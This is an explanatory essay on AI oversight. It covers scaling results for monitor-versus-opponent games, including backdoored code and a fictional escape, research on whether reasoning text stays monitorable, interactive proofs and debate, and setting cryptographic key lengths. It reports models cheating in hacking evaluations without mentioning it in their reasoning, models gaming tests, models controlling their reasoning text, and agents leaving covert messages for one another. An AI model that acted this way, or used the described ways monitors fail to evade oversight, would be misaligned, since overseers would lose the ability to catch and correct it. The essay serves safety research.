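| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden malfunction in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
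| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, opponents barely | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the best figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The judges' improvement was also not universal, since on one of the four sets of questions their scores were mostly flat. (Theorists study debate as a kind of proof system too, which is a separate matter from how well today's judges do.)

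Backdoor Code is the closest to the company's situation. An opponent had to alter a program so that it passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the opponent chose. The guard then inspected the program with its comments removed. Guards began with an advantage, and even the strongest opponents did not get much beyond 50% against the weakest guards. But this advantage shrank because opponents gained more from general capability than guards did.

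The more capable models gained because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, which is less alarming than the trend itself. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard than those from less capable models. There were exceptions, such as a backdoor by one of OpenAI's older models that all but three of the guards missed.

### Chains in which each system oversees a stronger one

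The success rates in the table are for oversight with more than one guard. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted if the check succeeds and then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. The table uses the best number of steps for each game.

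Whether a chain helps depends on the game. In an evenly balanced game with a slope of 1 for both sides, a single guard that is 400 points behind succeeds 9.1% of the time. Adding one model in between creates two contests, each with a 200-point gap, and the guard in each wins 24% of the time. Both guards succeed only 5.8% of the time, so the chain is worse than the single guard.

Now suppose that the task favours the guard by 400 points when general capability is equal. A single guard facing the same opponent wins half the time. With one model in between, each guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds with probability 58%. A third step lowers this to 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues calculate that in games that favour the guard more strongly, and with a larger capability gap to cover, chains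 can raise the success rate from about 5% to about 95%.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps and one step is best for larger ones, because opponents improve faster than guards. The chance of success generally falls as the final system gets stronger, whatever the number of steps.

Developers would also have to repeat the exercise for every new generation of models. If each round carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below 50% after seven rounds.

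### What the games leave out

None of these experiments tested a model with harmful aims of its own. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, and a model that role-plays an escape in a story may be much better or worse at a real one. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, were confined to a single program, and were often obvious to a human reader. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The calculation for chains treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one guard misses may undermine every later step.

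The measure of general capability is also doubtful, because Chatbot Arena voters reward pleasant answers as well as intelligent ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the lines fitted to them may not hold for models from late 2026.

In some respects, the guard in Backdoor Code had less to work with than the company's reviewing model. The guard had to judge a program stripped of comments, while the company's model has the agent's log and perhaps its reasoning text. The 10% success rate therefore doesn't predict the company's results. The company could learn more by applying the same method, plotting its own monitors' and agents' scores against general capability to see which line is steeper.

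### The "Loss of Oversight" report

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how long the monitor's advantages are likely to last. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and rated each for likelihood and severity. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The highest severity rating means the problem would substantially compromise a channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The ratings do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

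In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that reasoning text is currently the most informative source of evidence but is under significant pressure, and that monitoring actions alone is not enough, though it provides a minimum of oversight for tasks where a harmful action is plainly incriminating. For example, deleting a customer database would plainly incriminate a coding agent, but leaving a subtle error in the billing code would not.

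Test gaming, in which a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some audits. White-box methods, which examine a model's activations, are a promising fallback. Developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced methods are not mature enough to make up for the weakening of other forms of oversight. Future systems might also store their memories as strings of numbers instead of text, or keep changing their own weights after release, either of which would make them harder to inspect.

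The experts disagreed about several points that determine how serious all this is. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains what depends on each:

- Some future models may do all their reasoning in internal states and write none of it down. If such designs win out, developers lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.
- Monitoring actions, with the power to block or undo them, may or may not be enough to prevent harm. If it is not, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself has acceptable aims.
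- Developers set up "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The experts differ on how much a model's good behaviour there says about its behaviour elsewhere.
- Developers can train models to be honest or to reason more openly, but this might work only in situations that resemble the training.

The report mainly recommends that developers use several kinds of monitoring together, since existing techniques could probably have prevented some past failures. Developers should also state which properties of a model their safety arguments rely on, measure these regularly, and forecast whether they will last, so that the arguments "do not silently expire". They should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

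Keeping evidence out of training matters because a model trained until a monitor stops flagging it may have learned only to avoid being flagged. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes further training to make reasoning text more informative, and the same concern applies there. To tell whether the model has become more open or only appears so, a developer who tries this needs other evidence that was not used in that training.

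*Loss of Oversight* relies mostly on expert judgement and describes each separate path to degradation as uncertain. Taylor's personal view is that oversight is currently "not great, not terrible", and that developers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. The measurements researchers have published since May mostly concern reasoning text and give some idea of how fast developers are losing that ability.

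### Why reasoning text counts as evidence

Developers normally train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answers, without directly rewarding or punishing the reasoning text it writes first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, notes that this text may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor that sees only the answers misses a great deal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not mention it. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

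There is also reason to expect the reasoning text to be informative on hard problems. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, standard models have only a fixed amount of internal processing for each word, so they cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. Schulz (2025) bases a safety argument on this in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. The argument requires that the model lack dangerous capabilities when it works without reasoning text, and that a monitor be able to detect any dangerous capability that the text makes possible.

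Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how much models depend on the reasoning they write. A model tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. A model that didn't rely on its written steps would still reach the right answer. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the answer that followed from the wrong arrangement 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all did no better than chance once there were four or more swaps.

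This supports the use of reasoning text where a task requires many sequential steps. But Xin's data also suggest that this support weakens as models grow, because larger models can do more without writing it down. On problems with only two swaps, the smallest of the Qwen3 models given further training after their initial training solved 9% without writing anything, and the largest solved 58%. The frontier models that companies want to monitor are much larger than 14 billion parameters, so they may be able to take more unwritten steps.

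A model can need its reasoning text and still leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases and varied one fact about the patient. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without reasoning text. To see how much a fact mattered, they calculated

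R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact in the record and p₀ the rate without it. If the rates were 50% and 40%, R would be 20%, so at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses would owe something to that fact. An informative text should mention the fact's influence at least that often.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned either. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need many written steps for most of a problem and still take in one fact in a single internal step, or let that fact slightly influence the whole calculation. They expect the written reasoning to be reliable only when the thing being monitored itself requires long reasoning. If they are right, the reviewing model is more likely to catch the coding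 agent in an elaborate scheme than in a quick decision to cut a corner.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports evidence consistent with this. Every model tested sometimes broke the rules of a hacking exercise, often without reasoning about it in its text. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the forbidden one. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

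### Whether reasoning text stays informative as models grow

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on problems with checkable answers sometimes made reasoning text more informative, depending on the variety of the training data. They also found that better performance did not imply more informative text. How much the text reveals as models grow therefore depends on how developers build and train them.

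A model that can control what its reasoning text looks like could leave a plan out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little such control. That had changed by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning text, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

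OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from the model's reasoning text, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast attributes part of this to a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat its internal processing before it writes the next word. This weakens the limit on internal processing that forces a model to write out long reasoning. In May, AISI's experts disagreed about whether designs that hide reasoning would become dominant. By September, a leading model apparently had a design that goes some way toward hiding reasoning.

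OpenAI gives several reasons not to overinterpret the evidence that Astra could evade monitors. That evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In its tests, Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These points are fair, but the last one concerns what the model tends to do, not what a monitor would notice. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

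Outside researchers were alarmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to TNW (2026), people on both sides of the dispute had signed the July 2025 position paper.

Two months later, OpenAI published a more general and less comforting result. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines two indicators of how hard a model is to monitor through its reasoning text: what the model can do without that text, and how well it can control it. Models can do more without reasoning text as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some design changes. Their control over the text can increase with reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described above, and with training on text that other models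 wrote. Developers use all of these methods to make models more capable. The researchers call the indicators imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects data showing that models which predict text better can reliably do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models. AISI has tracked properties like reliance on written reasoning in new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May.

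Xin's result does not contradict these findings. Small models rely on written steps for problems they cannot solve without them, and larger or redesigned models can solve more problems without them. At any given time, some tasks are too long for even the best model to complete without written steps, and on those it should still do much of its reasoning in the text. The set of such tasks shrinks with each generation of models, starting with the easy ones.

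The company can check whether Schulz's first premise holds for its own agent by turning off the reasoning text and asking the agent, in a closed test, to plant a harmful change that the reviewing model would miss. If the agent succeeds, the premise is false for that kind of harm, and the reviewing model will have to find such harm in the code. If the agent fails, its reasoning text is worth reading, but the agent may not have tried its best, and the medical cases show that the text can still omit a factor that changed a decision.

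## Checks that hold whatever the system's ability

A more capable agent is no more likely to guess the approval code. This kind of security is *information-theoretic*, meaning that the adversary lacks information that no amount of computing can supply. Other safeguards can also be secure in this way, but each still depends on assumptions that the mathematics doesn't cover.

### Secrets and logs without a hardness assumption

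The classic example is the *one-time pad*. Two parties share a pad, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender compares the message and pad bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and the receiver reverses this with the same pad. An eavesdropper who intercepts 0110 can't tell whether the message was 0000 with the pad 0110, 1111 with the pad 1001, or something else. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about which one was sent.

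The pad must be random and secret, and it must be used only once, because anyone who combines two messages encrypted with the same pad can cancel the pad out. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that every cipher this strong needs a key at least as long as the message. This is practical for approval codes because they are short. A one-megabyte pad, carried by hand to the release server and the engineer's computer, covers 200,000 codes of 40 bits, and their secrecy no longer depends on public-key cryptography. A terabyte of model weights would need a terabyte of pad, and a courier who can deliver that safely could usually deliver the weights instead.

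*Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, divides a secret among several people. Shamir's method uses arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Suppose the secret is 5, the prime is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover the secret. The dealer picks a random line that has height 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives each person its height at x = 1, 2 or 3, which is 1, 4 or 0 respectively. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point lies on exactly one line for each possible secret, so one person's share reveals nothing about the secret. If the dealer uses a random quadratic curve instead of a line, recovering the secret takes three people. The company could use this method to split the key to its model weights among five employees, any three of whom could recover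 it. This assumes that no three of them conspire and that the machine on which they combine their shares is safe.

Neither method prevents tampering. Someone who flips a bit of a message under a one-time pad flips the same bit of what the receiver reads. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter described a way to detect changes that could protect the company's log. The logging program and an outside auditor share a secret number k and a long list of random secret numbers r₁, r₂ and so on, all smaller than a prime p. The program writes entry i as a series of numbers m₁ to m_L, the first of which gives the entry's length, and computes

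tag = m₁k + m₂k² + … + m_Lk^L + rᵢ (mod p).

The auditor later recomputes the tag. Because rᵢ is random and the program uses it only once, the tag reveals nothing about k. A forger who changes the entry has to guess how the tag changes, and the guess is right only if k is a root of a certain polynomial of degree at most L. It has at most L roots, so each attempt succeeds with probability at most L/p. For an entry of 15 kilobytes and p = 2^127 − 1, this bound is about 6 in 10^36, whatever the forger can compute.

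Each entry needs 16 bytes of fresh secret key. At a million entries a day, that is nearly 6 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Most systems that use this kind of tag, including those that use the common Poly1305, instead generate the rᵢ from a short key with a cipher, so they again depend on a hardness assumption. Like the keyed hashes on approval messages, these tags prove nothing to a third party, and they fail if an agent can read the logging program's memory.

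### The sum-check protocol

An *interactive proof* gives a similar guarantee for the truth of a claim. A weaker *verifier* asks a powerful *prover* questions chosen partly at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability.

Suppose the coding agent's environment has 40 on/off switches, and data can leak only under a setting that meets all 40 conditions. Each condition involves three switches, and each switch appears in three conditions. The agent claims that no setting meets them all. Checking this claim directly means trying all 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion.

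The claim becomes arithmetic if 1 stands for on and 0 for off. The condition "a, b or c is on" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The product of all 40 such expressions is a polynomial f that equals 1 for a leaking setting and 0 for any other. The sum of f over every setting is therefore the number of leaking settings, which the agent claims is 0.

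The *sum-check protocol* tests a claim about such a sum. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) illustrate it with f(x, y) = x + y, modulo 7. The sum over the four settings of x and y is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 5.

1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 2x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie at once. The prover sends 3x + 1 instead, whose values, 1 and 4, add up to 5.
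2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 6 to use as x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2, although the true value is 4.
3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The true answer is y + 5. The prover needs values that add up to 2, so it sends 3y + 3, with values 3 and 6.
4. The verifier draws a random y, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 12, which is 5 modulo 7. The verifier works out f(5, 3) for itself, gets 8, which is 1, and rejects the claim.

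The prover escapes only if a random draw lands where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. In the first round that happens only at x = 0, and in the second only at y = 1. The chance of escape is 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/7) = 13/49, or about 27%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so each round gives the prover a chance of at most d/p. Over n rounds, one for each variable, the error is at most

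nd/p.

In the small example this bound is 2/7, or about 29%. In the switch example, n = 40 because there are 40 switches, and d = 3 because each switch appears in three conditions. With a prime of about 2^61, the bound is 120/2^61, or about 5 in 10^17. The verifier receives 40 short polynomials and does a few hundred multiplications instead of trying a trillion settings. An agent that could solve any problem instantly would face the same odds. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned conditions of this form, doesn't change those odds either.

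The guarantee assumes that the prover cannot predict the verifier's draws. A prover that could predict that the verifier would choose x = 0 could lie every time without being caught. The 40 conditions must also describe the real environment.

Adi Shamir used this protocol to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The honest prover in his construction may need an impractical amount of time, which much later work has tried to reduce. Sum-check is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it needs exact numbers and they calculate with rounded ones. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed a version that tolerates small discrepancies and catches a false claim more reliably the further the claim is from the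 truth.

### Arguments, and provers that cannot talk to each other

Most proof systems in practical use are *arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In a typical design, the prover hashes its messages and takes the verifier's "random" questions from the hash. This produces a short document that anyone can check later without interacting with the prover. Some false claims also have documents that would pass the check, and security depends on nobody being able to find one.

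A dishonest prover can also retry in private until the hash gives it convenient questions, whereas in a live conversation the verifier would see the first failure and stop trusting the prover. For the 40 switches, about 2^54 attempts would be enough, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that Flock, a fast argument system, aims for 128 bits of security in each round for this reason. After the AI-discovered results of October, they doubt that oversight should rest on such assumptions. Others accept the risk for convenience. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) constructs short non-interactive proofs, assuming that a lattice problem is hard.

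A verifier that questions two provers separately can work without a hardness assumption. The first prover answers a series of questions about a long written proof. The second gets one of those questions, chosen at random, and the verifier rejects if the two answers differ. Since the second prover doesn't know what else the first was asked, it can only answer from a proof fixed in advance, and the first has to match it. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same model can play these roles, but they must not communicate once the questions begin.

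A multi-prover proof replaces a mathematical assumption with an assumption about its trusted base, namely that the provers are isolated from one another. A more capable agent is more likely to find a gap in that isolation. At OpenAI, agents in separate test runs left messages for one another on a shared package server. Even a slow covert channel could carry a verifier's question from one prover to another, since the question may be only a few dozen bits long.

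Guan and colleagues get the same effect from a single model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store anything where the verifier does not restore it.

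### When the computation includes human judgement

In the last step of the example, the verifier computed f(5, 3), although a switch can only be 0 or 1. A polynomial has a value at that point, but an engineer cannot say whether a release would be harmful with a switch set to 5. Oversight often depends on such judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement.

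No clever design can fully repair this. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that if a result depends on every one of a huge number of human answers, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change. A prover with a false result must then have misreported more than that fraction, and *t* random spot checks all miss the false answers with probability at most

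(1 − ε)^*t*.

If ε is 0.31, then 77 checks bring this below 1 in 2 trillion.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a robust computation, a majority vote among up to 67 million judgements about which digit an image showed. A small image classifier stood in for the human judge. The verifier consulted it about 80 times, and the theorem limits the chance of accepting a false result to 1 in a trillion. The experiment measured only the resources used in honest runs.

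A majority vote is a favourable case because its result usually doesn't depend on a few answers. If one harmful line among 10,000 is enough to make a release dangerous, the result is not robust, and engineers would have to check nearly every line. Chen and colleagues suggest making the result robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps against careless reviewers, but the result would still depend on the few answers about the harmful line. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the robustness requirement by having people sign their answers. The verifier must then trust the signers and a hash function, and the signers still have to answer every question.

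### Debate and its premises

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting a second AI system find the step worth checking. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. For example, one system, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice must also state how many there are in each half of the range. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

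With optimal play, debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, and this remains true when the computation relies on human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which one debater writes down the result of every step and the other points to one mistake. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

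Debate needs a debater who argues for the truth and can find the lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. In their test, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

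A liar can sometimes make an argument that is infeasible to refute. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, but to refute her argument he must name a range that contains a factor, which means factoring the number. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In this unusual case, the difficulty of factoring protects the liar, so a faster factoring method would help the overseer.

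Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem with *doubly-efficient debate*, which requires one debater to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater then needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and people judge only a small number of steps, however long the argument is. But few arguments about complex software exist in this form.

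*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces *prover-estimator debate*, in which one debater, Alice, can leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into smaller ones, and the other debater, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. To earn a reward, Alice must pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of her four subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a probability of 75%. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob is off by only 25 points. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his error falls to about 6 points, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

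The method requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A true claim with only unstable arguments loses the debate, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

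| Version | What the mathematics guarantees | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Optimal play gives the right answer to any PSPACE question | Both debaters play optimally, and the judge gets the last step right |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater with moderate computing beats any liar | A full argument in checkable steps exists, and the debaters can predict human judgements accurately |
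| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator can limit what a dishonest prover gains, with comparable effort | True claims have stable arguments, training finds the strategies in the theorem, and the final human judgement is right |

The judge is a weak point in every version of debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing how one side argued, without changing the underlying evidence, moved 369 people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the two debaters will be equally able or that either will be truthful. Two copies of one model are equally able, but they may both miss the same things.

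The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is also an average over many questions, so it permits a wrong answer to a rare and important one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) makes this explicit. Its safety case is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and one of its four main claims is that the setting can tolerate some errors. No theorem about debate establishes that claim or the other three, which are that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, and that it will stay honest in use.

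### What a machine-checked proof settles

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong in its first version because the definition of stability did not work. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so it would have rejected the original proof, but it could not have supplied a better definition.

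Once a checker has accepted a proof, what remains open is whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose the company wants a proof that its server never releases code without approval, and an engineer writes:

for every release R, there is an approval A with time(A) < time(R).

A server that obtains one approval on its first day and then releases any code without further approval satisfies this statement. The engineer could require a separate approval for each release, containing the hash of the released code. That would rule out such a server, but the statement still wouldn't require the engineer to have read the code. The checker would accept a correct proof of either version of the statement.

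A formal statement can differ from the one in the paper, even when the authors are careful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked one of their main theorems in Lean, but the formal protocol takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters, and some of its constants differ from the paper's. They advise readers in doubt to trust the formal constants.

A more capable system still cannot prove a false theorem, but its ability can make a badly worded theorem more dangerous. If the company asks an agent for a server and a proof that it meets the first statement, a weak agent will probably write an ordinary server that asks for approval each time. A stronger agent that searches many designs is more likely to find one that meets the statement in a way nobody wanted. The company would be relying on the intended design being the easiest to find. It can reduce that risk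 by having people write the statement, keeping it short enough to read, and testing it on cases it should exclude, such as a log with two releases and one approval.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend such proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards, and that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety. In the proposed approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

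An obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong. Suppose the proof shows that harm has a probability of at most ε in the model, and that the model's probability for any event is within δ of the real one. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the real guarantee is about one in a thousand, and a better proof would not improve it. Nobody knows how to measure δ for a system that acts among people.

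Supporters can reply that the model does not have to be exact. The proof could cover a wide range of possible models, and safety would then require only that the range include the true one. The operators could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple, cautious controller when the two diverge. This is a good reply for narrow tasks, but for broad ones, a range wide enough to include every surprise may also include worlds in which nothing useful is provably safe. Comparing predictions with events helps only if the model's errors show up before they do harm, and an error of one in a thousand may take thousands of observations to notice.

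The world model may also leave out a whole kind of effect, as the proof about secrets in seL4 left out timing. A more capable system is more likely to come across such an effect, so whether the world model is adequate can depend on the system's ability, even though the proof does not. The company could reasonably attempt a guarantee for its release server, which handles a few kinds of request under rules its own engineers wrote, but a guarantee that the released software will not harm customers would need a model of the customers.

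## Setting a security margin, in cryptography and in AI oversight

Any safeguard that depends on what an attacker can do needs a security margin, because attackers improve while the safeguard is in use. Cryptographers have methods for setting this margin. The company could apply them directly to the encryption on its agent's weights, but it would have to adapt them for the reviewing model, starting by deciding what to measure.

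### A key length for a given year

Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) reduces the choice of a key length to four inputs: how long the protection must last, how large a margin the user wants, how fast attackers' computing power grows, and how fast their methods improve.

Lenstra and Verheul set the security margin by comparison with DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, which has a 56-bit key. The user names the last year in which they would have trusted DES, and the method finds a key that will be as hard to break in some later year as a DES key was in the year named. The default is 1982, the year of the standard's first scheduled review. A user could instead require, for instance, that breaking a key be a million times harder than the largest published attack. Lenstra and Verheul objected that a million is an arbitrary number and that published attacks are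 a poor guide to what attackers can do.

They measured effort in MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the computing that a single VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, can do in a year. They counted a year's work by an ordinary PC of 1999 as 450 MIPS-years. Searching for a DES key takes about 0.5 million MIPS-years, or 1,100 years on that PC, and they assumed that this was out of reach for a commercial attacker in 1982. For a later year *y*,

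infeasible effort = 500,000 × 2^(12(*y* − 1982)/18) × 2^((*y* − 1982)/10) MIPS-years.

The first power of two reflects computing power per dollar, which they expected to double every 18 months. The second reflects attackers' budgets, which they expected to double every ten years. For 1992 the two factors are about 102 and 2, which gives roughly 100 million MIPS-years. For 2012 they are 2^20 and 2^3, which gives about 4 trillion. That is 2^23 times the effort of 1982, so the 56-bit key needs 23 more bits, which makes 79. (The table in their paper prints 80.)

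The required length therefore grows by about 0.77 bits a year. The user sets *y* to the last year in which the protection matters. A keyed approval message that expires within minutes in 2026 needs a 90-bit key, while model weights that must stay secret until 2036 need a 98-bit key. A firm that would have trusted DES until 1995 can subtract about ten bits from either figure. AES with a 128-bit key meets the default standard until 2075.

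The fourth input, progress in attacks, depends on the type of scheme. Lenstra and Verheul assumed none for symmetric ciphers, because they expected users to abandon any cipher found to be weak. For RSA they assumed that attacks would become twice as effective every 18 months, in addition to the growth in computing power, because that was roughly the rate over the previous 25 years. For elliptic curves they gave figures both with no progress and with progress at the RSA rate. The resulting key lengths for 2026 are 2,236 bits for RSA and, for elliptic curves, 170 bits without progress or 205 bits with it.

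Official bodies have recommended longer keys. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists minimum symmetric key lengths of 112 bits from NIST for the years to 2030 and 128 bits from BSI, the German security agency, for 2023 to 2026.

No public attack has yet overtaken the 2001 figures. Under their default settings, 512-bit RSA keys were adequate only until 1986, and researchers first publicly factored one in 1999. Keys of 896 bits were adequate until 1998, and the public factorisation with Claude's help came in 2026. These gaps of 13 and 28 years count only published attacks, so they may make the figures look more cautious than they were.

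### Secret attacks and sudden collapses

Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that unpublished attacks are many years ahead of published ones. They tell a story about Mike Wiener, who in 1993 published a design for a million-dollar machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours. After Wiener presented it at a conference, somebody praised the work and offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price.

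Their formula also covers only systems they considered unlikely to collapse suddenly. They named two collapses that had already occurred. A new type of attack wiped out the popular "knapsack" schemes in the 1980s, and three independent groups later showed that one special class of elliptic curves is easy to break. They feared that any new insight into elliptic curves in general, such as a subexponential attack, might be fatal. The Bochum algorithm of October 2026 is such an attack, though so far only a theoretical one.

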